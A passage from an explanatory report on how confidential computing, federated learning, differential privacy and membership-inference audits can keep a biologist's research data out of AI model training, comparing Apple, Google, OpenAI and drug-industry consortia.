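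Providers rely on a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, an isolated area inside a server. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops the rest of the machine from reading it, including the software that administrators normally use to control the server.

The biologist can't see the server, so she needs evidence that an enclave will receive her script and that the software inside won't copy it. Part of this evidence comes from *remote attestation*, in which the hardware signs a report identifying the software the enclave is running. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a *measurement*, a hash of the software being loaded. Changing one character of the software would produce a completely different hash. The enclave also creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching private key, which stays inside the enclave and is the only key that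 can decrypt the message. The chip puts the measurement and the public key in the report and signs it with a third key, which the manufacturer built in. NVIDIA fuses this signing key into its recent AI chips at the factory and never exposes it to software or to the host machine.

The user's laptop verifies the signature on the enclave's report and confirms that the measurement matches a software version it accepts. If both checks pass, the laptop encrypts the script with the enclave's public key. The enclave decrypts the script, the model repairs it, and the enclave sends the answer back encrypted. The signed report has to include the public key, because otherwise the provider could forward a genuine report from one machine and get the user to encrypt the script for another.

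The signature is most convincing when the signer and the operator are different companies. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes enclaves as separating whoever runs the chip, such as Microsoft's cloud, from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data. If Intel's chip signs the report, Microsoft can't misstate what its server is running without Intel's help or a flaw in the chip.

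A measurement identifies the software but doesn't reveal what the software does. The provider can publish the software so that researchers can study it and check that its hash matches the measurement. It can also record every version's measurement in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. If a user's laptop rejects versions that aren't in the log, the provider can't run a special version for that user, or for a single week, without leaving a permanent record.

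Confidential computing needn't slow the model down much. NVIDIA claims up to 98% of normal performance, although this is a best case from the company that sells the chips. Some NVIDIA systems can protect eight chips together, which is enough to run an open model the size of Kimi K2.6.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is the most complete published description of a working system. Apple's AI features handle simple requests on the user's iPhone, iPad or Mac and send harder ones to servers that Apple designed for the purpose. The document explains how these servers are supposed to prevent anyone, including Apple's staff, from reading the requests.

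Suppose the biologist asks her Mac to summarise her notes on the experiment. Apple's system offers the Mac a small group of nodes, and the Mac encrypts the request only for those whose software measurements appear in Apple's public log. Another company's relay hides her internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying her. This makes it hard for someone who has tampered with one node to steer her notes to it.

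Apple left administrative tools such as remote login and general-purpose logging off the nodes. The only logs and metrics that can leave a node are those Apple has specified in advance. A node runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while it is running. The node deletes each request after answering it and changes its storage key at every restart, which makes anything it wrote to disk by mistake unreadable. An Apple engineer who wanted to record failed requests for debugging would have to put the code in a new release and enter that release in the public log.

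Apple promises to publish the software image of every production version of Private Cloud Compute within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software updates come out if that is sooner. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified copy of the node's software on a researcher's own Mac. Researchers can send prompts to demonstration models, change the code and look for leaks. They can also read the source code of some important components. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that attestation doesn't cover.

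SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* describes a flaw, catalogued in 2026, that let an attacker write files to a node as it started up. Attestation covered the installed software but not some configuration files, so the node could have passed the check with altered settings. Outsiders working in the Virtual Research Environment found the flaw, and Apple fixed it and paid a $150,000 reward. SoftwareSeni also mentions research showing that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's published software exactly from source code. They have to study much of it as machine code, which takes longer and makes it easier to miss something.

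A deeper weakness is that Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers, writes the software and runs the data centres. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple has an independent observer monitor the checks it makes before certifying a node, which makes it harder for Apple to certify an untrustworthy machine. Users still depend on a single company for most of the system.

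### Google's Private AI Compute

Google uses a similar system for AI features on its Pixel phones. According to the company's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), requests enter through enclaves on AMD processors, and the Gemini models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google says its "hardened" TPU platform gives protection comparable to an enclave's.

The phone relies on Google to check most of this. According to Anderson and colleagues, the phone encrypts data with a public key it already has. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the private key and decrypts data for a server only if Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network, has approved that server after checking its attestation.

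Outsiders also have less to inspect. Google publishes hashes of the software but not the software itself, so a researcher can tell that the software has changed but not what changed. In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence and more of the software in later releases. Its main outside evidence at that point was the NCC Group audit, on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days.

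The auditors gave the most notable problems low ratings. But they didn't examine the AMD enclave platform, and they had to rely on a screen share to check that programs didn't save the contents of their memory when they crashed. They also couldn't confirm Google's claim that only three programs handle users' raw data. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not if "Google, as a whole organization" decides to expose users' data. For example, Google could have Borg Prime approve a modified server.

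That conclusion should reassure someone who mainly worries about a curious administrator. It is less help to a researcher who wants to keep her work out of the next Gemini model, because Google itself would decide whether to train on it. Apple could also deceive its users, but it would have to certify hardware that misreports the software it is running, whereas Google could use its ordinary internal controls.

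### What OpenAI has documented

OpenAI has published much less about its system, Private Inference. It is part of a product family called Private Intelligence, which OpenAI's website describes as meant for "sensitive business work". *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the product page describes confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls that isolate customers' data while the model runs. The page labels the feature alpha, an early test stage. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds OpenAI's term "attested confidential environments", so the company evidently intends to use remote attestation.

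OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that a small group of customers had started testing the feature. The project's leader, Shekar, called it a first step and said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity. iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* notes that OpenAI gave no date for a wider launch. According to the Chinese site IT之家, OpenAI had not disclosed how the system was built or who was testing it.

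| | Apple | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own servers | AMD processors and Google's TPUs | Not disclosed |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Mainly Google's internal systems | Not disclosed |
| What outsiders can inspect | Software images, some source code and a public log | Hashes of the software and an audit summary | No software or hashes announced |
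| Who can use it | Users of Apple's AI features | Users of certain features on Pixel phones | A small group of business customers |

A lab considering Private Inference should ask whose key signs the report, whether the lab's own software checks it, and whether OpenAI will publish the software that the hardware measures. Until OpenAI answers, outsiders can't confirm that the design prevents it from reading prompts. The feature is aimed at businesses, whose data OpenAI already promises not to use for training. It would give them evidence for that promise, but it doesn't help individual ChatGPT users.

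### From attestation to a no-training claim

Suppose the biologist's university uses a service as open as Apple's and wants evidence that her script won't become training data. The hardware's report includes a hash of the software that will receive the script. It matches the hash of the published copy, so the two are the same. Researchers trace how this software handles a prompt and find that the text can leave only in an encrypted answer to her laptop, and that the software doesn't save it to a log or permanent storage. If they are right and the hardware works, nobody else outside the enclave has a copy to put in a training set.

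The university can check this argument before the biologist sends anything, without access to the developer's training data. A canary or membership inference can reveal a breach only after a model has trained on the text. The argument covers only text that goes through the enclave, so it isn't a proof about a training run, which would have to account for every dataset the developer used.

If the enclave keeps the text inside, it blocks the first three training channels: the text, the user's preferences, and tasks with checkable results. It also stops staff from reading the user's failed session, which is how the fourth channel usually works.

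The hardest part is showing that the software cannot send the text out. A large server program has many routes by which data can leave, and researchers may miss one. They also need to check whether anything computed from the text can leave. In principle, software inside the enclave could train on the biologist's corrections and export only the changes to the model's parameters, so the developer would benefit from her words without their ever leaving the enclave.

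Google's design allows a more limited kind of export. Where Google needs analytics, software in enclaves combines many users' data and releases only anonymous statistics. These could protect the biologist's privacy completely, yet Google could still learn from them that Gemini often fails at merging tables. A privacy audit might reasonably approve the statistics, but an auditor checking whether usage data helps build the next general model would need to know what they contain and who receives them.

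### What can still reach the provider

The provider still learns some metadata, because it has to route each request to a server. Apple tries to limit this metadata to what it needs to choose the right model. Anderson and colleagues found that an observer of Google's system could work out the length of a request and its answer, because Google didn't pad messages to hide their size. The timing of requests can also reveal information. A business service would probably reveal more metadata than Apple's, since the provider has to know which account to bill.

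Safety monitoring deliberately lets some information out of the protected environment. OpenAI, for example, offers Private Inference alongside Private Safety Processing, which sends the company alerts. An alert that only selects one of ten fixed categories reveals almost nothing about the research, but one that includes a sentence of explanation could reveal the central idea of an experiment. Customers should therefore ask to see the alert format.

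Users can also send the same content outside the enclave. The biologist might paste her script into a bug report, open it in Cursor with Privacy Mode off, or send it to OpenAI to appeal a safety alert. The script's protection would then depend on the recipient's ordinary promises.

Even an accurate attestation can describe unsafe software. *Is private inference real yet?*, a scorecard of companies that offer attested AI services, reports that in May 2026 a group of models from the provider Redpill started with settings that let the operator log in to the machine remotely. The hardware measured the settings correctly, so a user's device would have accepted the report. Someone had to read the startup instructions to discover the problem, which outsiders can't do if a provider publishes only hashes.

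### When the operator is the threat

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware behind many of these systems. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included keys for signing attestation reports, some from fully updated machines. Nvidia's protection for AI chips depends on the same processors, so the researchers could run AI software without any protection and still pass Nvidia's check.

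In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that its protections don't cover physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same view. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that AMD planned no firmware updates and that Intel can't fix its memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

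The manufacturers' position is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, who would have to get into a guarded data centre. But the biologist wants protection from the provider, which may own the data centre and employ the guards. If the provider extracted a signing key, it could run the model on a server it could read and send her laptop a valid report from there. She could not detect this from the attestation.

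Attestation would still make a breach harder than it is under an ordinary no-training clause, which a provider can break through a careless logging change. With attestation, somebody would have to tamper with hardware on purpose, knowing that the company was deceiving its customers, and a single witness could expose the deception. As with cloud hosting, customers can reduce the risk further by choosing a service in which the model's developer doesn't control the data centre.

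TEE.fail targeted Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, while Apple's nodes use its own chips. Apple also designed its system to withstand skilled attackers with physical access. It takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture and seals each server with a tamper switch. It also spreads requests across many nodes, so an attacker who broke into one node could read only a small share of the requests. These measures protect users from outsiders and most employees, but Apple carries them out itself. Google's front-end enclaves use the AMD technology that TEE.fail broke, and the NCC Group audit did not cover that platform.

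The same hardware can also protect a developer's model from its customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the secrecy of the model and the secrecy of the data as separate goals. A developer could in principle install a closed model on a university's own server without letting the university copy the parameters. This would give the university some of what Los Alamos has without requiring the same physical security. But developers have a reason to refuse, because the university would have physical access to the server, which the TEE.fail attack requires.

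### How long the protection lasts

Like zero data retention, confidential computing protects past prompts well, because once an enclave deletes them, neither a new owner nor a court can obtain them from it. A judge could order the provider to start keeping prompts, but under Apple's design the provider would have to publish the changed software in the public log before users' devices would accept it.

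Each software update can change what happens to future prompts. Apple's devices send data to nodes running any version in its log, so they would send prompts to a version that stored them if Apple had logged it. Outsiders might wait up to 90 days for the software image and then need more time to find the change. The log therefore makes secret changes difficult but doesn't stop Apple from making changes that users would dislike.

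OpenAI's Tetali lists software updates among the challenges for such systems. One solution is for the user's software to reject every new version until someone has reviewed it. *Is private inference real yet?* rates the provider Near AI higher when customers connect through a program that does this. A university could do the same, but its staff would need to review each release quickly, because the service would stop until they finished and some releases fix security holes.

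The system also needs a way to revoke leaked signing keys, and users' devices have to reject reports signed with them. Revocation works only if somebody knows about the leak, and an operator that secretly extracted a key from its own server would have no reason to report it. If a weakness affected a whole generation of processors, the manufacturer could revoke all their keys, but that would also shut down every honest service that used those processors.

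Finally, the provider can withdraw the service or leave its newest models out of it. A hardware shortage could lead it to do either, and OpenAI is still acquiring capacity. Withdrawal doesn't expose prompts that the enclave has already deleted, but it could expose the next one if the lab's assistant automatically switches to an ordinary server, and the biologist might not notice the switch. Her lab should set the assistant to stop when attestation fails, then test it by requiring a measurement that no server matches and confirming that it sends nothing.

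## Federated learning: drug companies and FlexOlmo

*Federated learning* lets several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. Each keeps its raw data on its own machines and sends out only changes to the model. Drug companies have trained models on their trade secrets this way. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, used a related method for FlexOlmo, a language model from which data owners can later withdraw their contributions. Organisations choose federated learning because they want to train on research data, whereas most of the other safeguards are meant to stop anyone from doing so.

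### Averaging updates without pooling records

Suppose two firms want a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic. One has 100 records and the other has 300. A coordinating server sends both firms the current model, in which one parameter has the value 2.0. Each firm trains its copy on its own records for a while. The parameter rises by 0.4 in the smaller firm's copy and by 0.8 in the larger firm's. The firms send these changes, called *updates*, to the server, which averages them in proportion to the number of records:

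(100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.8) / 400 = 0.7.

The shared parameter becomes 2.7, and the server sends it back to both firms for another round. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the server does the same for each. Google researchers introduced this method, *federated averaging*, for mobile phone data that was too sensitive to collect in one place.

The server in this example receives each firm's update, which can reveal something about the records used to compute it. *Secure aggregation* hides the individual updates. The two firms first agree on a random number, say 5,137, and keep it secret from the server. The smaller firm multiplies its update by its number of records to get 40, adds the random number and sends 5,177. The larger firm gets 240, subtracts the random number and sends −4,897. When the server adds the two messages, the random numbers (or *masks*) cancel and leave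 280. Dividing by the 400 records gives 0.7 again, without revealing the 40 or the 240 to the server. In a larger group, every pair of firms can share a mask, and practical systems choose the masks so that each message looks completely random.

With only two firms, masks can't hide either firm's update from the other. If the smaller firm knows that the total is 280 and its own share is 40, it can work out that its rival's update was 0.8. With ten firms, each can subtract only its own share, which leaves the sum of the other nine shares.

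### Ten drug companies and one model

From 2019 to 2022, ten large drug companies trained a shared model in a European project called MELLODDY to predict how small molecules would behave in laboratory tests, or *assays*. For example, an assay might test whether a molecule blocks a certain protein. Each company treated its decades of assay results as trade secrets, because patents didn't yet cover most of the molecules.

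Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, report that the main prediction tasks used about 100 million measurements, covering some 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 assays. Testing every compound in every assay would have produced about 800 billion results, so the companies had about one in 8,000. The companies added around two billion cruder measurements from mass screening to help with training.

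The companies prepared the data on their own premises. They converted each molecule into a *fingerprint*, a list of the small chemical fragments it contains, and removed the original structures and assay names before loading the data onto the training platform. The platform identified each assay only by a column number, and the company kept the file matching numbers to assays. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the fact that two companies own similar molecules can be a trade secret. The project therefore couldn't compare the companies' collections directly to decide which molecules to use for training and which for testing.

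The model had two parts. In its simplest form, a *trunk* turned the fingerprint x into a shorter description of the molecule,

h = σ(W₀x),

where σ is a simple non-linear function. Each company then had its own *head*, which turned that description into predictions for its own assays, ŷ = Wₙh. All ten companies trained the trunk's parameters W₀ together through secure aggregation. Each trained its head Wₙ alone and never sent it anywhere. At the end, a company received the common trunk and attached its private head. Its competitors therefore benefited from its data through the trunk, but they couldn't use the finished model to predict results in its assays or see what those assays were.

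MELLODDY combined participants' updates after every training step, which was feasible because it had only ten participants, all companies with large computing budgets. In federated averaging in the strict sense, participants take many steps between exchanges, which saves communication but can make the model worse.

According to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), all ten companies ended up with better models than they had trained alone. The gains were small. A later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports that the shared model closed 4% of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect one when sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% when predicting a number. A company whose own sorting model scored 0.70 out of 1 would have reached about 0.712. The review also reports a 12% median increase in a measure of how often the models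 could make a confident prediction, which may matter more to a chemist working with unfamiliar molecules.

The gains were much larger for safety tests and for assays of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Companies run similar versions of these tests, so their data probably had more in common. Adding data kept improving the models, but by less and less. The companies had therefore done a lot of work for a modest improvement in most tasks, and a company with a large dataset of its own might reasonably have chosen not to join.

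### What updates and finished models reveal

Oldenhof and colleagues were most worried that one company would learn that another was working on a particular compound, which could reveal the other company's business strategy. They tested for this risk with membership inference, a statistical test of whether a record was in the training data. The test was over 90% accurate when the attacker had the update from a single company.

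An update can reveal so much partly because the update to W₀ has a column for every chemical fragment, and that column is zero if no molecule in the batch contains the fragment. Someone who sees the update can therefore list the fragments that might be in the batch and rule out any molecule that contains a fragment not on the list. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) describes the same problem in models that process text, where the update can show which words a participant's batch contained. If the biologist's lab took part in federated training on its chats, an update could reveal the name of an unpublished gene without containing a sentence she had written. Larger batches make such inferences harder because they contain more of the possible fragments or words.

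Oldenhof and colleagues chose secure aggregation as the main defence. This hid each company's update from the server, but a participant could still test the combined update and learn that someone in the group had used a particular compound. The participant couldn't tell which company as long as all ten took part in every round. If one company dropped out and the compound's traces disappeared at the same time, the others could guess whose it was.

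The project also assumed that participants would follow the rules while trying to learn what they could. Auditors checked the software, and Oldenhof and colleagues argued that a company that sabotaged the training would probably damage its own model more than its rivals'. Assuming that participants will follow the rules is sensible for ten companies that have signed a contract and want the result, but it would be less safe in a network that anyone could join.

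Secure aggregation does not prevent the finished model from leaking training data, because an attacker no longer needs the updates. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) tested attacks on networks that predict molecular properties, using only the networks' outputs. The attacks identified some training molecules in every dataset and type of network tested. Molecules from the rarer class were the most exposed, and in drug discovery these are often the active compounds that a company most wants to hide. The risk was lower for networks that represented molecules as graphs of connected atoms. A consortium therefore has a privacy reason, as well as a commercial one, to limit who can use its model.

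### Who receives the OpenFold3 consortium's model

A newer group of drug companies, the AI Structural Biology Network, has used federated learning on the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The network has nine member companies, and Apheris, a Berlin company, runs the technology. Five members (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, an open model that predicts how proteins fold and how drug molecules bind to them. Academic researchers had built OpenFold3 from public data to reproduce Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

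Public data is scarce for the protein structures drug companies need most. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. The five companies contributed 20,167 structures from their own programmes.

Each company ran the training inside its own computing environment on 16 Nvidia H100 chips for close to a month. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that each company trained for ten steps, sent an update of roughly two gigabytes and waited for the combined model. All five had to finish before the next round could begin, so the slowest company determined how long each round took. Apheris chose this method so that the companies would contribute equally.

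Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that, on 1,056 structures held back from training, the share of high-quality predictions of how protein and drug fit together rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The new model beat the strongest public model by ten or eleven percentage points and did better than any version fine-tuned on one company's data alone. The gain was far bigger than MELLODDY's, perhaps because the companies were adding to a small stock of relevant public structures, whereas MELLODDY's participants already had large collections of their own. However, the figures come from Apheris, which sells the technology. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, noted in September 2026 that the work hadn't been peer reviewed and that independent researchers couldn't freely test the model.

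Only the members that take part in a project receive the resulting model, and they own its weights. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, quoting an earlier Nature report, says the consortium had no plans to offer the model to anyone else. The companies don't have to publish their improvements to the original OpenFold3, which academic scientists gave them, because its licence, as R&D World notes, is permissive and lets companies adapt the model and build commercial products on it.

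The network's next project, AISB Bind, has similar terms. In *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* (September 2026), Apheris announced that AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson would train a model to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Each company will receive the model to run and adapt on its own systems. Apheris expects the final versions in early 2027.

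It is less clear what Apheris may do with the results. In the same announcement, Apheris writes that its networks produce superior models "delivered as modular, agent-callable building blocks through Foundry", its commercial platform. It doesn't say whether Foundry customers outside a project can get the models trained in it. If the members own the weights, Apheris should need their permission, and a company thinking of joining could ask for the contract to require it.

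Members can check some of this themselves. Each company vetted Apheris' software before installing it and allowed only outgoing connections from its environment. But a company can't tell from the size of an update whether its structures are leaving. The companies contributed an average of about 4,000 structures each. At an assumed 0.3 megabytes per structure, that is 1.2 gigabytes, so a single two-gigabyte update could hold a company's whole dataset. To check, the company has to examine the software that produces the updates.

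Apheris also says it attacks the trained models to confirm that they don't leak sensitive information. A failed attack is useful evidence, but members will hold copies of the weights for years, and a better attack could succeed in that time.

### Lilly's TuneLab

The American drug company Eli Lilly uses federated learning on different terms. Its TuneLab platform gives selected biotechnology companies free use of models that Lilly trained on its own research. In return, the biotechs let Lilly's models train on their data. *Forces of Law 2026* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that Lilly values its original training data at more than $1 billion.

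Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* describes the exchange. TuneLab began with 18 models, including some that predict the properties of small molecules and some that assess antibodies. A biotech trains a model on its own data and sends back an update. Lilly combines the updates and sends everyone the improved model. Lilly makes no claim on the biotechs' intellectual property. According to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*, a third party hosts the platform so that neither side has to reveal its data to the other.

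Lilly is open about gaining better models from TuneLab. Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project". World Pharma Today's *Revvity and Lilly expand Lilly TuneLab access via Signals* reports that Lilly has also extended TuneLab to users of Signals, Revvity's research software. This should bring in more companies and data.

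TuneLab can be a good deal for a small biotech, which gets models based on far more experiments than it could afford to run, without showing Lilly its molecules. But Lilly, a larger company that may compete with it, also gets better models, partly because of the biotech's work. Lilly runs the exchange, and a biotech that leaves can't take its contribution out of Lilly's models. In the OpenFold3 project, by contrast, the companies that supplied the data own the result together. Both arrangements leave raw data with the companies that own it, so a company can learn very little from that feature alone about who will benefit from its data.

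### FlexOlmo: modules an owner can take out

Once a server has averaged several companies' updates, one company's contribution is hard to separate from the rest. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere tried to avoid this problem by keeping each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model.

Each data owner starts with a copy of the same language model, trained only on public data. The owner freezes that model, adds a new module and trains the module on its own data, using its own machines. Owners don't need to coordinate with one another. Because every module is trained alongside the same frozen model, the modules learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another. Each owner then hands over the finished module instead of the data.

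The combined model is a *mixture of experts*, a design in which a component called the router decides which modules process each token. The router has a list of numbers rᵢ for each module i. If the model represents a token as x, the router scores each module by computing rᵢ · x. It then turns the highest scores into weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and combines the outputs of those modules:

y = Σ wᵢEᵢ(x).

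Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of module i. Developers normally train the router on all the data, which would require the owners to share their data. In FlexOlmo, each owner derives its module's rᵢ from its own text and adjusts rᵢ while training the module. Whoever assembles the model can then combine the modules and their rᵢ without further training. To remove module k, they delete Eₖ and rₖ, and the router divides the work among the remaining modules.

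The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' modules raised the average score by 41% relative to the public model alone. The combined model did 10.1% better than earlier methods of merging separately trained models, and it beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. When the researchers removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. However, they used seven datasets as stand-ins for private collections, so the results don't show how well the method works on organisations' confidential, messy records.

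Sharing a module can still expose the data it was trained on. When the researchers gave the model the openings of documents from its mathematics training data, it reproduced what came next, nearly word for word, for about 0.7% of them. That rate is low, but it would mean about 700 documents in a collection of 100,000. The risk might be acceptable to a publisher but probably not to a hospital.

FlexOlmo's main advantage over the drug companies' systems is that its modules can be removed. If a regulator ordered a developer to delete what it had learned from one tool's users, the developer could delete one module and keep the rest of the model. But an owner can be sure of removal only from copies it controls. If the combined model is already public, anyone can keep an old copy that includes the module.

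FlexOlmo is also a general language model, so a research institute that contributed a module trained on its scientists' chats would help improve it, even though the institute could withdraw the module later. To avoid this, an institute could use the same method privately, training a module on its own usage data and combining it with the public model on its own servers, without ever sharing the module.

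### Differential privacy and its cost

Secure aggregation hides who sent an update, and FlexOlmo allows a contribution to be removed, but in both cases the finished model can still reveal its training data. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by limiting how much any single record can change the result of training.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

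Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The left side is the chance of getting a result in S when the record is in the data, and the right side sets an upper limit on it based on the chance without the record. If ε is close to 0, the two chances are almost the same, so an attacker learns almost nothing about whether the record was there. The small δ allows for rare failures. A developer usually meets this bound by limiting how far each example can move the parameters in a training step and then adding random noise, which hides the effect of any one example but makes learning less accurate.

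In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling a model "private" can create a false sense of security if its developer applied differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data. VaultGemma's own guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words of ordinary English.

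Suppose the biologist's description of her experiment fits in one such sequence, and a model trained without it would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain sentence from it. Since e² is about 7.4, training on it could raise the chance to no more than about 7.4 in a million. But if her draft paper fills five sequences, training on the whole draft could raise the chance by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which guarantees very little. The actual leak could be much smaller, but she couldn't rely on that. A lab that wanted to protect whole projects would need a guarantee that treated each project as one record, which would require more noise for the same ε.

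Differential privacy considerably reduces a model's quality. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the share of factual claims that were correct in answers from VaultGemma and from Gemma 3, a model of about the same size that Google trained without differential privacy.

| Topics | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | VaultGemma (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
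|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma was hardly more accurate on science than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Google trained VaultGemma on the data mixture for Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* acknowledges that private models are still less useful than non-private ones but argues that developers can narrow the gap systematically. MELLODDY's researchers also considered differential privacy but rejected it because their model lost too much accuracy. Even a small loss could remove a drug company's reason to take part if it expects to gain only a few per cent from sharing.

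Even perfect differential privacy wouldn't keep research data from improving a general model. It limits what a model learns from any one record, but the model can still learn what many records have in common. If ten thousand scientists complain that an assistant drops their control samples, the developer can use those complaints to train a differentially private model to stop dropping them, although nobody could tell from the model whether the biologist had complained.

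### Who gets the weights

All these methods hide raw data while training a model on it. A company could truthfully tell users that their prompts never leave their laptops, and still use federated learning to train its next general model on those prompts. It could still use the first three training channels (text, preferences and checkable tasks). A promise not to collect or store data wouldn't prevent this, though a promise not to *train* on it should.

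Whether federated learning keeps research data out of general models therefore depends on the rules about who gets the trained model and what they may do with it.

| Project | Who gets the trained model | Can an owner take its contribution out? |
|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Each company gets the shared trunk and keeps its own head | Only by retraining the trunk |
| OpenFold3 consortium | The members that took part, which own the weights | Only by retraining |
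| TuneLab | Lilly, which sends improved versions to its partners | Only by retraining |
| FlexOlmo | Whoever the owners give their modules to | Yes, from copies the owner controls |

MELLODDY's model predicts assay results from chemical fingerprints. It can't write code or answer questions, so a frontier developer that obtained it couldn't simply merge it into a chatbot. Research groups that want to speed up one field without helping general AI can get part of what they want by training a narrow model, with or without federated learning.

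Narrow models can still help general ones indirectly. Someone who is allowed to query a model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate it, which Oldenhof and colleagues list as a known threat. A frontier developer could ask a consortium's model for a million predictions and add them to its own model's science training. Restricting access to the weights doesn't prevent this if the consortium sells unlimited predictions. The consortium's contract should therefore specify whether anyone may train on the model's outputs, whether a member may pass the weights to an AI developer, and what happens to a member's copy if another company buys that member.

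These rules matter even more when the shared model is a general one. Suppose the biologist's institute and four others together fine-tune an open-weight coding assistant on their scientists' corrections. They would have feedback from more people than any of them could gather alone, which the experiments on usage data suggest would help, and each script would stay at its author's institute. The institutes could also check one another's software, as the drug companies did. But all five would have a copy of the weights. If a programmer at one institute posted the assistant online for other scientists to use, a frontier developer could download it, and the other four institutes couldn't get it back.

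## Audits: can anyone show that data was not used?

An outsider might be able to prove that a frontier developer trained on the biologist's script. If a model completed an unpublished sample number from the script, that would be strong evidence. But a model's failure to complete the number wouldn't show that the script stayed out of training, because models learn from far more text than they memorise. Auditors can try to get round this problem by testing models from outside or by examining developers' records. The European Union and California also require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

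### What a model's predictions give away

A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts a text. Training lowers the loss on the text the model learns from, so a model that predicts a text unusually well may have trained on it. Membership inference uses this to test whether a model trained on a given record. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They trained a separate model to judge from a model's predictions whether it had learned from a given record, and found that the services' models could be vulnerable.

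Researchers report two rates for such a test. The *true positive rate* is the share of used texts that the test correctly flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unused texts that it wrongly flags. With a false positive rate of 1%, a university that tested 10,000 scripts would get about 100 false alarms even if the developer had used none of them. The AUC, a common summary of both rates, is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen used text higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

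Most tests do little better than guessing on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five of them on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on a public collection called the Pile, so Duan and colleagues knew which texts the models had seen and which the Pile's creators had held back. No test scored above 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub, where the best reached 0.69 for the largest model. The GitHub result is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to test a script, but 0.69 is far too low to support an accusation.

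Duan and colleagues found two main reasons for the poor results. First, developers train on enormous datasets, usually in only about one pass, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, used and unused texts overlap. In the average unused biomedical paper from PubMed Central, 41% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. When the researchers changed a tiny fraction of the words in a used text, the tests classed it as unused with high confidence. A developer that lightly rewrote users' conversations before training on them would therefore probably escape detection, even if it did not intend to.

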